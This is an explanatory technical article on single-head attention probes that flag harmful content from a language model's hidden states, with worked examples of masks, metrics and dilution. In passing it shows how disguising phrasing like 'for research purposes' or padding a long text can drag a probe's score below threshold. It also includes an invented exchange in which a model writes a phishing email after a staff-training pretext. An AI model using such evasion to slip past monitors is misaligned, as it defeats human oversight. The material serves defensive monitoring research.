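# Single-head attention probes for detecting harmful content in language models, with causal and sliding-window masks

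## What a probe reads and what it is asked to decide

A single-head attention probe is a very small classifier that detects harmful content using the vectors a language model has already computed while processing a text. It weights the tokens by a learned rule and returns one score. The mask determines whether that score can depend on the whole text, only the tokens so far (a causal mask), or only the most recent tokens (a sliding-window mask). AI companies already use related probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind Google DeepMind's probes against cyberattack requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic built into a defence against people seeking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

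### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network), which works on one token at a time. Each part computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It carries information between layers but does no processing itself.

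The hidden state h_t is the residual-stream vector of token t at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used in many probe studies, it holds 4,096 numbers. The probe's builder has to choose the layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and Kramár and colleagues used a middle layer of Gemini. The residual stream may not be the best input for a probe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports better probes from the outputs of the attention and MLP parts.

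A token's hidden state contains information about earlier tokens as well as the token itself. In the question "how do I set it off?", the token "it" is the same whether the sentence before was about a firework or a pipe bomb, but its hidden state differs because the model's attention has copied information from that sentence. Attention at position i draws only on positions j ≤ i, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, so the hidden state h_t contains nothing from later tokens. A sliding-window mask stops the probe from reading old hidden states directly, but it can't remove information the model has already copied from old tokens into newer ones.

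There is evidence that those vectors contain information about harmfulness. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 18 pairs of models, each pair a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The probes could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models, and instruction tuning did not systematically improve this. In all 18 pairs, it instead strengthened the later computation that pushes the model towards a refusal. A model can therefore carry a sign of harm that a probe can detect and still comply, which is a good part of the reason to use probes. Detection isn't guaranteed, though, because some of the jailbreaks in the study (prompts that get a model past its safety training) left only a weak sign of harm.

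### Three simple probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states. The developer collects texts labeled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, runs the model over them, and fits the probe to predict the labels from the hidden states. The probe outputs a score s, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts to a number between 0 and 1. If that number passes a threshold, the system takes action.

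The last-token linear probe reads only the final hidden state of a text with T tokens:

s = v·h_T + b

Here v is a learned vector as long as the hidden state, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and b is a single learned offset. At a hidden size of 4,096, the probe has 4,097 parameters. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, probed the last token so that everything relevant would appear before it.

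The mean-pooled linear probe scores every token and takes the average:

s = (v·h_1 + v·h_2 + … + v·h_T)/T + b

A probe that averages over tokens also needs 4,097 numbers. It weights every token equally, so a harmful passage of 40 tokens in a text of 4,000 contributes 1% of the average.

An MLP probe inserts a layer of m units between the hidden state and the score:

s = u·ReLU(A h + c) + b

A is a learned table of m × 4,096 numbers, c and u are learned lists of m numbers each, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A linear probe can only add up evidence from the separate entries of the hidden state, whereas an MLP probe can respond to combinations of them. The MLP probe has 4,096m + 2m + 1 learned numbers in total. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) used MLP probes of width 128 and 512, which would have 524,545 and 2,098,177 learned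 numbers at this hidden size. The formula can be applied to the last token alone, or to every token with the scores then averaged, as in Kramár and colleagues' version. Averaging the hidden states first gives the same result as averaging the scores afterwards for a linear probe, but not for an MLP probe, because of the ReLU.

Probes described as small vary widely in size. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the number in the Llama-3.1-8B model they read. A single-head attention probe is near the small end of the range. In its basic form, it has two learned vectors totaling 8,192 numbers, plus an offset. The vector v gives each token a value, as above, and the vector q determines how much weight that token gets.

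### Four questions about one conversation

A classifier has to be trained on a more specific question than "Is this harmful?" *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation model, predicts three things about an exchange: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. The streaming model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) classifies the user's whole prompt, then reclassifies the response at every new token so the surrounding system can stop the response partway.

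An invented conversation shows how much the answers can differ. A user asks for an email that impersonates a bank and tricks customers into revealing their passwords. The model refuses. The user then claims the email is for staff training, and the model complies. It writes a friendly opening line, then the fraudulent email, then an offer to adjust the tone. Suppose a passage counts as harmful only if it gives harmful help itself, and the developer wants to stop the model once such help begins.

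| Where the conversation has got to | Latest request harmful? | Latest response harmful? | This passage harmful? | Stop now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Yes | None yet | No | No |
| Refusal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second request | Yes, in disguise | None yet | No | No |
| Friendly opening line | Yes | Not yet | No | Only on a forecast |
| Fraudulent email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer to adjust the tone | Yes | Yes | No | Too late |

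In the refusal row, the hidden states carry information about the harmful request, for the reason given above, so a probe that has learned to detect harmful requests may well give a good refusal a high score. The offer to adjust the tone has the opposite problem because it is a harmless sentence inside a harmful response.

A friendly opening line contains nothing harmful, but the text so far may give good reason to expect harm later. Cunningham and colleagues give each exchange a single label and have the probe estimate, at every token, how likely the exchange is to be harmful given the text so far. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a linear head that likewise produces a risk score for the response so far at each token. A high score on the opening line would be a false alarm if the question is whether that line is harmful, but a useful early warning if the question is whether to stop.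 A developer could also decide to act before the model answers. Kramár and colleagues study only that case, with probes that read the user's input.

Some probes detect something other than harm. McKenzie and colleagues look for "high-stakes" interactions, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. A patient asking for medical advice can be in a high-stakes conversation without anyone doing anything wrong. The study's results are good evidence about how probes behave, but its percentages don't apply directly to harm detection.

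### Measuring a probe

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the probe flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, and lowering it makes the probe flag more texts of both kinds. Suppose two probes score the same 5 harmful and 10 harmless texts.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the harmful texts | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.20 |
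| Scores of the harmless texts | 0.92, 0.50, eight below 0.40 | Seven from 0.30 to 0.60, three below 0.20 |
| Recall with no false positives | 20% | 80% |
| Recall at a 10% false-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Partial AUROC, up to a 10% false-positive rate | 0.02 of a possible 0.10 | 0.08 of a possible 0.10 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Of the 50 possible pairs here, probe A ranks 45 correctly and probe B ranks 43, so A has the higher AUROC. But A gives one harmless text a score of 0.92, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging it misses four of the five harmful texts. B scores one harmful text far too low, but can catch the other four with no false alarms.

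AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is also the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. Partial AUROC counts only the part of that area below a maximum false-positive rate, here 10%, and B scores much higher than A on this measure. The *roc_auc_score* function in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, rescales partial AUROC so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. On that scale, A would score about 0.58 and B about 0.89.

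Performance at low false-positive rates matters because most traffic is harmless. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day flags 10,000 of them. Outside toy examples too, a detector can have a high AUROC but miss many cases at a low false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91, yet their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined hidden states with outwardly observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set. With its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 64%, below the 80% requirement set in advance.

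AUROC can also obscure improvements. He et al. started from a baseline with an AUROC of 97.4%, which left little room to improve. Their new training method raised AUROC by less than one percentage point, but it raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55%. AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a probe is fit for use.

### Why developers want probes

The obvious alternative to a probe is a text monitor, a separate language model that reads the conversation and classifies it as harmful or not. Text monitors can be more accurate. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, at a 1% false-positive rate, the best text monitor caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the best probe caught 43%. But a text monitor has to process the conversation itself, and Kramár and colleagues point out that one about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service. A probe uses hidden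 states that the model already computed to answer the user, so it adds only its own small calculation. This saving depends on having access to a model that is already running on the text. Anyone who wants to screen old documents with a probe has to run a model on them first.

The single-head attention probe began as a baseline in a study of sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into interpretable features. Kantamneni and colleagues were testing whether these autoencoders make better probes, and they added attention-pooled probes as stronger baselines, which helped cut the autoencoders' win rate from 19.6% to 8.7%. McKenzie and colleagues then applied the design to high-stakes conversations and picked it as their best probe, by a small margin. Shabalin and Belrose (2025), writing for the research group EleutherAI, extended it to several heads and credited Kantamneni and colleagues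 with the earliest version they knew of.

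## How a single-head attention probe computes its score

For every token, a single-head attention probe computes a token value, v·h_t, which measures how harmful the hidden state looks, and an attention score, q·h_t. A function called softmax turns the attention scores into weights:

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / (exp(q·h_1) + exp(q·h_2) + … + exp(q·h_T))

Every weight is positive, and together they add up to 1. The probe's score is the weighted average of the token values, plus an offset:

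s = a_1(v·h_1) + a_2(v·h_2) + … + a_T(v·h_T) + b

The learned parameters are q, v and b, which total 2d + 1 numbers when each hidden state has d numbers. Adding the same offset to every attention score would have no effect, because it would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same calculation in a different order. The probe first averages the hidden states using the weights a_t, and a linear classifier then scores the averaged vector. The result is identical because v·(a_1h_1 + … + a_Th_T) equals the sum above. This order makes it easier to see that v is an ordinary linear classifier, but the token-by-token sum shows where in the text a score came from.

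The probe has a single query, q, which is learned in training and applied at every position. In a transformer's own attention, by contrast, every token forms its own query and compares it with other tokens. EleutherAI likens the probe's design to cross-attention with a single learned query token. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, call it fixed-query or QV attention. "Fixed-query probe" is the clearer name where readers might confuse the probe's attention with the transformer's.

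### Five tokens worked through

Suppose a text has five tokens with attention scores 0, 0, 2, 1 and 0, and token values −1, −1, 3, 1 and −1. The offset b is zero.

| Token | Attention score | Exponential | Weight | Token value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 | −1 | −0.076 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 | −1 | −0.076 |
| 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.564 | 3 | 1.691 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.207 | 1 | 0.207 |
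| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.076 | −1 | −0.076 |
| Total | | 13.11 | 1.00 | | 1.67 |

The attention probe's score is about 1.67, which the sigmoid converts to 0.84. With the same token values, a mean probe gives a score of 0.2, a last-token probe gives −1 and a maximum probe gives 3. At a score threshold of 1, only the attention and maximum probes flag the text.

Token 3 gets more than half the weight although its attention score is only 2 points above the lowest, because the weights depend exponentially on the scores. A token that scores 2 points higher than another gets 7.4 times the weight, one that scores 5 points higher gets 148 times, and one that scores 10 points higher gets about 22,000 times. Small changes in the scale of q or of the hidden states therefore affect the weights a lot. If the hidden state of token 3 were three times as long, its attention score would be 6 and it would get about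 98% of the weight. Alfano and colleagues rescale each hidden state to a standard size before their probes use it, which removes such differences in length.

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which used probes to classify short stories, found that the softmax weights often concentrated on a single token. A developer can check for this by computing the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, and dividing it by the entropy of equal weights, as EleutherAI did for its probes. The ratio for the five tokens here is 77%, so the weights are noticeably uneven but far from concentrated on a single token.

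### Why the probe needs both q and v

Now suppose the five token values stay the same, but the attention scores of tokens 2 and 3 are swapped. Token 2, with a value of −1, now gets 56% of the weight, and token 3, with a value of 3, gets under 8%. The score falls from 1.67 to −0.28, so the probe no longer flags the text, even though the text contains the same evidence of harm, as measured by v.

McKenzie and colleagues plotted the token values and attention scores for the words of two real prompts. In one prompt, "money" and "launder" had the highest token values and also high attention scores, so the probe classified the prompt as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" had a high token value, but the attention scores were highest on "research" and "purposes". Those words had lower token values, and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

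Training might produce this pattern because words that state a purpose are often informative, and a probe that gives them weight can avoid flagging an alarming word in an innocent sentence. But someone who wants a jammer can write "for research purposes" as easily as a researcher can, and the probe has no separate way to check whether it's true.

Attention weights can also give some idea of what a probe has learned. When EleutherAI looked at the strongest examples for its single-head probes, the one trained on a dataset of biographies gave weight to gender-related words. But a hidden state contains information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on "it" shows which position the probe draws on, while the evidence at that position may come from an earlier word.

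### Simpler probes as special cases

If q is a vector of zeros, every attention score is zero, every weight is 1/T, and the attention probe becomes the mean probe. EleutherAI initializes q to zero and v randomly, so any unequal weighting of tokens is learned from the training data.

Setting q = v/τ, where τ is a temperature the developer sets, gives the softmax probe. It still computes a weighted average, but the tokens with the highest values always get the most weight. As He and colleagues put it, the attention probe follows a similar strategy but takes its weights from a separate linear projection. The softmax probe has only d + 1 parameters besides τ. A high temperature brings the score close to the mean of the token values, and a low one close to the maximum. In the five-token example, the score is 2.59 at τ = 1 and 0.77 at τ = 5, the setting McKenzie and colleagues used.

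At a temperature of 2, the softmax probe gives 1.67, the same as the attention probe. The attention scores in this example rise by half a point for each point of token value, so a separate q adds nothing on this text. A softmax probe can never score a text below the plain mean of its token values, because it always shifts weight towards the higher ones. The attention probe can, and in the swapped version it gave −0.28 when the mean was 0.2. A separate q therefore mainly lets the probe ignore a token that v scores as harmful. This helps when the token is a false alarm, but it causes the problem in the jammer case.

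An attention probe needs an extra component to reproduce the last-token probe. A hidden state contains no information from later tokens, so it can't indicate that its token is the last one unless the chat format puts a recognisable marker at the end. EleutherAI's version adds a learned position bias, c·t, to each attention score, where t is the token's position and c is one extra parameter. In the five-token example, the probe's score is 0.96 with c = 1 and −0.96 with c = 5, and it approaches −1, the last token's value, as c grows further. A large negative c would select the first token instead. The probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study has no position bias.

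The attention probe can do worse than these simpler probes, even though it includes them as special cases, because training may not find the best settings and the training data may not resemble the test data. On one of EleutherAI's two groups of datasets, even attention probes with eight heads were not clearly better than last-token probes, which are one of these special cases.

### What a weighted average can't do

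The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the weighted average can't be higher than the highest token value or lower than the lowest:

lowest v·h_t + b ≤ s ≤ highest v·h_t + b

In the example, the score must lie between −1 and 3 whatever the attention scores are. If the highest value in another text is 0.8 and the threshold is 1, the probe can't flag that text for any choice of q. Raising b or lowering the threshold could get it flagged, but would also raise the score of every harmless text by the same amount relative to the threshold. A fixed-query probe can therefore catch a harmful text only if the value of at least one hidden state is high enough by itself to reach the threshold.

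The same holds for longer passages. Split a text into two parts, and let Z_1 and Z_2 be the sums of the exponentials in each part, and s_1 and s_2 the scores of the parts. The score of the whole is then

s = (Z_1 s_1 + Z_2 s_2) / (Z_1 + Z_2)

provided that the hidden states are the ones from the full text. In the example, tokens 1 and 2 score −1 and tokens 3 to 5 score about 2.15. Weighting these by 2 and 11.11 gives 1.67 again. If both parts are below the threshold, the whole is below it too. This also means that the probe doesn't accumulate weak evidence. Twenty mildly suspicious tokens with a value of 0.4 produce a score of 0.4, and so do two thousand.

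A user might ask what time a neighbour usually leaves for work and, several messages later, how to open a particular kind of lock. Each question is ordinary, but together they suggest a burglary. The fixed-query probe scores the tokens of each question separately and averages the results, without comparing one question with the other.

The probe can still catch the conversation if the language model has already connected the neighbour with the lock. While processing the question about the lock, the model may copy information about the neighbour into the newer hidden states and build a representation of a planned break-in. If v responds to that representation, the token value rises, which can raise the probe's score. The limit applies only to combinations that the model has not already represented in its hidden states.

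This makes the choice of layer important. The model might connect the two questions only in a layer after the one the probe uses, so the probe can't benefit. It might not connect them at all, particularly if answering the lock question doesn't require it. Or it might represent the connection in a form that a linear token value can't pick up. An MLP can help only with this last problem.

### Adding an MLP before the attention

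Kramár and colleagues pass each hidden state through a small MLP and give the result to the attention probe:

y_t = MLP(h_t)

The probe then uses q·y_t and v·y_t in place of q·h_t and v·h_t. The MLP has two layers of width 100 with ReLU, and all heads share it.

An MLP can respond to combinations of features, so a request for step-by-step instructions can raise the token value when the subject is explosives but not when it is baking. The attention score can also depend on combinations, so the token "research" can get weight in some contexts and not in others, as long as its hidden state contains information about the context.

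But the MLP works on one token at a time. The score remains a weighted average of token values, now v·y_t, so the bound above still applies. If the neighbour and the lock are in different hidden states, the MLP doesn't combine them.

Most of the parameters are in the first layer of the MLP, which takes in the whole hidden state. At a hidden size of 4,096, that layer has 409,600 parameters and the next has 10,000, by the study's formula, which has no offsets inside the MLP. A single head adds a q and a v of 100 numbers each, and the final offset brings the total to 419,801, about 51 times the size of the plain probe.

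Computation per token rises by about the same factor. The plain probe needs around 16,000 operations per token and the MLP version around 840,000, counting multiplications and additions separately. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 16 billion operations to process each token, so the MLP probe adds about 0.005%.

Similarly, Alfano and colleagues' fixed-query probe uses nearly all its computation to prepare the input for attention. It first compresses a hidden state of 5,120 numbers to 64 features. The study reports 655,616 operations per token, of which 655,360 are for the compression and 256 are for the products with q and v.

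### Adding more heads

A second head has its own query and its own value vector. It weights the tokens in its own way, and the probe adds the results of all the heads:

s = (weighted average from head 1) + (weighted average from head 2) + … + b

With H heads and no MLP, the probe has 2dH + 1 parameters, or 65,537 for eight heads at a hidden size of 4,096. When the heads follow Kramár and colleagues' MLP, each extra head adds only 200 parameters, so the ten heads they use by default add little to the probe's size.

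Adding heads loosens the limit on combinations. Suppose one head detects questions about when a house is empty, and another detects questions about opening locks. Each outputs about 1 when its subject is present and about 0 when it isn't. If the probe adds these outputs and has a threshold of 1.5, the two questions together trigger it but neither does alone. No single hidden state has to indicate harm on its own, because each head can draw its evidence from a different token. Each head's output still lies between its lowest and highest token values, but the sum of the outputs can exceed the score of any single token.

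The heads can't detect how the two questions are related. The same two heads activate when a user asks about the neighbour's working hours in order to return a ladder, and then asks about the lock on their own shed. Adding up the heads' outputs can show that both subjects are present, but not whether the lock belongs to the neighbour.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* follows a common practice: it trains the attention probe from three random starting points and averages the three scores. If the averaging comes before the sigmoid, the result is a three-head probe with each value vector divided by three. However, training the copies separately does not particularly encourage them to specialise in different subjects, whereas heads trained together can do so.

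Extra heads also make the weights harder to interpret. EleutherAI found that their entropy generally increased with the number of heads, so each head tended to spread its weight over more of the text. A developer can see how a single-head probe computes its score by displaying two numbers per token. An eight-head probe has sixteen numbers per token, and the same token may raise the harm score through one head and lower it through another.

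### Comparing tokens with each other

A self-attention probe drops the fixed query. Each token i forms its own query from its hidden state and compares it with a key from every token j that it may draw on. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025), a theoretical study of transformers, sets out the standard formula with three learned tables, one each for queries, keys and values. Written for one token, and with a linear classifier at the end, it becomes:

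a_ij = exp((Q h_i)·(K h_j)) / (sum of the same exponential over all permitted tokens)

s_i = w·(sum over j of a_ij V h_j) + b

Q, K and V each turn a hidden state into m numbers, and w is a list of m numbers. The probe has 3dm + m + 1 parameters, or 393,249 for a hidden size of d = 4,096 and m = 32. It scores each token separately, so the developer also needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the highest.

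In the fixed-query probe, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on those two tokens. Token 3 in the example gets 2.7 times the weight of token 4, and would in any text where their hidden states were the same. In a self-attention probe, the ratio also depends on which token supplies the query. A token in the question about the lock can give most of its weight to the earlier question about the neighbour, while a token in a question about lunch gives it almost none.

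The pairwise comparison doesn't by itself remove the weighted-average limit. The product w·(V h_j) is another linear token value, and s_i is a weighted average of those values. The comparison changes only the weights, so with one head and a linear classifier, some token must still have a high value for the text to get a high score.

The bound does much less harm, though, because a high value can now affect the score only when another token gives it weight. Say the question about the neighbour has a value of 2 and everything else, including the question about the lock, has a value of −1. If only the lock tokens give weight to the neighbour question, a conversation with both questions scores near 2, and a conversation with either one alone stays near −1. A fixed-query probe with the same values can't do this, because adding the lock question only adds tokens with a value of −1, which makes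 the text look safer.

The probe needs another component to exceed the bound. Alfano and colleagues' version, which they call global attention, has eight heads and an output gate. Such a gate usually multiplies each number in the attention result by a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the current token. It can suppress the numbers that lower the score and keep the others, so the final score may be higher than any single token's value. A second attention layer or an MLP after the attention would also work. With either addition, the probe is effectively a small transformer and can build combinations that the language model never represented.

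Global attention needs more computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of T tokens, Alfano and colleagues estimate 655,616T operations for their fixed-query probe and 819,328T + 1,024T(T + 1)/2 for global attention, where the last term comes from comparing pairs of tokens. The following totals apply both formulas to a short text and to texts of about the median and maximum lengths in the study's test set.

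| Tokens in the text | Fixed-query probe, operations | Global attention, operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.66 billion | 1.3 billion | 2 |
| 19,200 | 12.6 billion | 204 billion | 16 |
| 221,100 | 145 billion | 25,200 billion | 174 |

For a short prompt, the pairwise probe needs little computation and may be worth using. In long agent sessions, comparing tokens accounts for nearly all of the computation. The probe also has to store the keys and values of every earlier token it may need. With eight heads of 32 numbers each, that is 512 numbers per token, or about 113 million for the longest text. The fixed-query probe can process the same text with two running sums per head. A sliding-window mask would limit the pairwise probe's computation and memory, but if the lock question and the neighbour question were further apart than the window, the probe could no longer compare them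 directly, which was the reason for using it.

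## Choosing a whole-text, causal or sliding-window mask

A mask determines which tokens can contribute to the probe's score at token t. A whole-text mask allows all T tokens, including those after t. A causal mask allows tokens 1 to t. A sliding-window mask allows only the latest w tokens up to t, or all tokens so far if there are fewer than w. Developers usually apply a mask by setting the attention score of every excluded token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the excluded tokens get no weight and the other weights still add up to 1.

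For a fixed-query probe, the score at token t becomes

s_t = (sum of exp(q·h_j) × (v·h_j)) / (sum of exp(q·h_j)) + b

where both sums run over the allowed tokens j. In a self-attention probe, the mask determines which tokens j the probe can compare with token i.

### The five tokens under each mask

The five tokens from the earlier example have a whole-text score of 1.67. A causal mask and a two-token sliding window give the following scores at each token.

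| Token | Attention score | Token value | Causal score | Score with a window of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.15 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 1.67 | 0.46 |

For a fixed-query probe, the last causal score always equals the whole-text score, because both masks allow the same tokens at the end of the text and the hidden states contain nothing from later tokens in either case. The causal mask matters only for scores before the end of the text, so a developer who wants one score for a finished text can use either mask.

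At a threshold of 1, both masks trigger an alarm at token 3. By token 5, the harmful passage is over and the windowed score is back below the threshold, but the causal score is still well above it. Five more tokens like token 5 would lower the causal score to 0.93.

Which behaviour is better depends on what happens after an alarm. Alfano and colleagues want the score to fall below the threshold when the model refuses a harmful request, so that the refusal can go through. The windowed score suits that purpose. But someone checking whether a document contains harm anywhere needs the rolling maximum, because the harmful passage may have left the latest window. The rolling maximum is the highest window score so far, so it can't fall as the text continues. Here it is 2.52.

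### Masks in a self-attention probe

A self-attention probe can classify the same finished text differently under a whole-text mask and a causal mask. In the conversation about the neighbour's working hours and the lock, suppose the probe has learned to give weight to the neighbour question only when the query comes from a token in the lock question. A whole-text mask allows this comparison in either order, but a causal mask allows it only if the user asks about the neighbour first. If the user asks about the lock first, the probe with the causal mask misses the connection unless it has also learned to attend from the neighbour question back to the lock question.

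That makes the whole-text mask attractive for reviewing finished conversations, but it is poorly suited to live use because each new token can change the score of every earlier one.

If the probe has a single attention layer, the last token gets the same score under the whole-text and causal masks. With two layers, its scores can differ, because the second layer uses the vectors that the first layer computed for earlier tokens, and those vectors depend on the mask.

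A sliding window also reduces computation. By Alfano and colleagues' formula, a window of 2,048 tokens reduces the operations needed to compare tokens in the longest text in their test set from about 25 trillion to about 460 billion. With a fixed window, the number of operations grows only in proportion to the text's length.

### Old text in new hidden states

The model copies information from earlier tokens into later ones, so even a probe with a ten-token window can respond to much earlier text. For example, if a user describes a pipe bomb and writes "Now give me the next step" 500 tokens later, the probe may give that sentence a high score even though it looks innocent on its own.

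A short window is therefore less restrictive than it sounds. To judge ten tokens in isolation, a developer would have to run the language model again on those tokens alone.

The same copying can give a good refusal a high score, even if the window covers only the refusal. Changing the mask won't fix this, so the probe has to learn a v that separates a harmful request from a refusal to answer it.

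A developer also can't rely on the model to carry every important detail forward. The model learned to copy information that helps it predict the next tokens, and a remark from 100,000 tokens ago may not help with that even if it is important evidence of what the user intends.

### Updating a causal score token by token

A live causal score looks expensive because every new token changes the softmax weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that a fixed-query probe doesn't need to recompute them. Let Z_t be the sum of the exponentials up to token t, and A_t the weighted average of the token values, without the offset b. When the next token arrives, the sum becomes

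Z_{t+1} = Z_t + exp(q·h_{t+1})

Every old weight shrinks by the same factor, Z_t/Z_{t+1}, so the old tokens keep their proportions relative to each other. The probe can therefore treat everything it has seen so far as one item with value A_t and total weight Z_t:

A_{t+1} = (Z_t A_t + exp(q·h_{t+1}) × (v·h_{t+1})) / Z_{t+1}

Now let β = exp(q·h_{t+1})/Z_{t+1}, which is the weight of the new token. The old tokens have the remaining weight, 1 − β, and the update simplifies to

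A_{t+1} = A_t + β(v·h_{t+1} − A_t)

The average moves a fraction β of the way towards the new token's value. In the example, Z is 9.39 and A is 2.15 after token 3. Token 4 has an exponential of 2.72, so Z rises to 12.11 and β is 0.224. Token 4's value is 1, which is 1.15 below the average, so the average falls by 0.26 to 1.89, as in the table.

There is one numerical problem. Z can become too large for the computer to store: in 32-bit arithmetic, a single attention score of 89 is enough. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by storing the logarithm of Z instead, which they call the log-normaliser and write as ℓ:

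ℓ_{t+1} = m + log(exp(ℓ_t − m) + exp(q·h_{t+1} − m))

Here m is the larger of ℓ_t and the new attention score. Neither exponent can be above zero, so neither exponential can overflow. The new token's weight is β = exp(q·h_{t+1} − ℓ_{t+1}).

The probe keeps only A and ℓ for each head and discards each token's hidden state after using it. Ten heads therefore need 20 stored numbers, however long the text is. A self-attention probe can't do this, because each new query changes the relative weights of the earlier tokens.

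### Computing and storing a window

Kramár and colleagues' windowed probe starts from softmax weights α_j and, in each window, divides the weighted sum of the token values by the sum of the weights:

window average = (sum of α_j × (v·h_j)) / (sum of α_j)

The probe doesn't need later tokens, even if those softmax weights are defined over the whole text. Each α_j is exp(q·h_j)/Z, with the same Z for every token, so Z cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. In the example, tokens 3 and 4 have whole-text weights of 0.564 and 0.207. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.731 and 0.269, and a score of 2.46. Using only the exponentials, 7.39 and 2.72, gives the same result.

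A window's score depends only on the hidden states in it, so the same hidden states get the same score however long the text is.

The probe has to store an attention score and a token value for each token in the window, because it must remove the oldest token when a new one arrives. For a window of w tokens, that is 2w numbers per head, or 200 in total for Kramár and colleagues' default of ten heads and ten tokens, plus the highest score so far. Subtracting the oldest token's term from a running sum would save some arithmetic, but it risks large rounding errors. If a token whose exponentiated attention score is a billion leaves the window, 32-bit rounding can leave an error of about 30 in a sum whose other terms are around 1. With ten tokens, the probe can easily recompute the sum at each step.

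With several heads, the developer must also choose whether to add the heads' scores before or after taking the maximum. If the probe adds them first, a single window has to contain all the evidence. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead takes each head's highest token value anywhere in the text, then adds these values. It can therefore combine evidence from passages that are far apart, such as the neighbour and lock questions, but it can also raise a false alarm by combining two unrelated passages in a harmless text.

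### How a window changes the effect of q

A windowed probe can flag a text that the same probe would pass when scoring the whole text, even when dilution over a long text isn't the problem. In the version of the example with the attention scores of tokens 2 and 3 swapped, the whole-text score was −0.28 because token 2 got most of the weight. A window of two that covers tokens 3 and 4 excludes token 2. Their attention scores are 0 and 1, which gives a window score of 1.54. At a threshold of 1, only the windowed probe flags the text.

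This is useful if token 2 was an irrelevant distraction, because the sliding-window probe then detects harm that the whole-text probe missed. But if token 2 was the explanation that made token 3 innocent, the window has removed it. In the "jammer" prompt, for example, a window containing "jammer" but not "research purposes" might well produce a high score.

The attention scores only determine how the weight is split among tokens in the same window, so the weights add up to 100% even if every score is very low. With a window of one token, q has no effect, and the rolling maximum is the highest token value in the text. A window as long as the text gives the ordinary attention probe, which is a weighted average over all tokens. Other window lengths fall between these two extremes.

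For given values of q, v and b, the rolling maximum can't be lower than the whole-text score. The whole-text score is a weighted average of the scores of consecutive, non-overlapping windows, the first of which may be shorter, so at least one window must score as high as the whole text. Switching to a rolling maximum without changing the threshold can therefore add true and false alarms but can't remove any. A comparison between masks is fair only if the developer sets a new threshold for each.

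### Dilution in long texts

Dilution is the loss of a short harmful passage's influence as the text around it grows. Suppose a text of n tokens contains 10 harmful ones, whose attention scores are all g points above those of the other tokens. The harmful passage gets the following share of the weight:

10 exp(g) / (10 exp(g) + n − 10)

To reach one half, it needs

g = ln((n − 10)/10)

The next table shows this gap for different text lengths, and what happens to a probe whose gap stays at 4.6, which is just enough for 1,000 tokens. Harmful tokens have a value of 3 and the others −1, with no offset, so the score is exactly 1 when harmful tokens get half the attention weight.

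| Tokens in the text | Gap needed for half the weight | Harmful passage's weight with a gap of 4.6 | Score with a gap of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 92% | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 9% | −0.64 |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 1% | −0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.5 | 0.1% | −1.00 |

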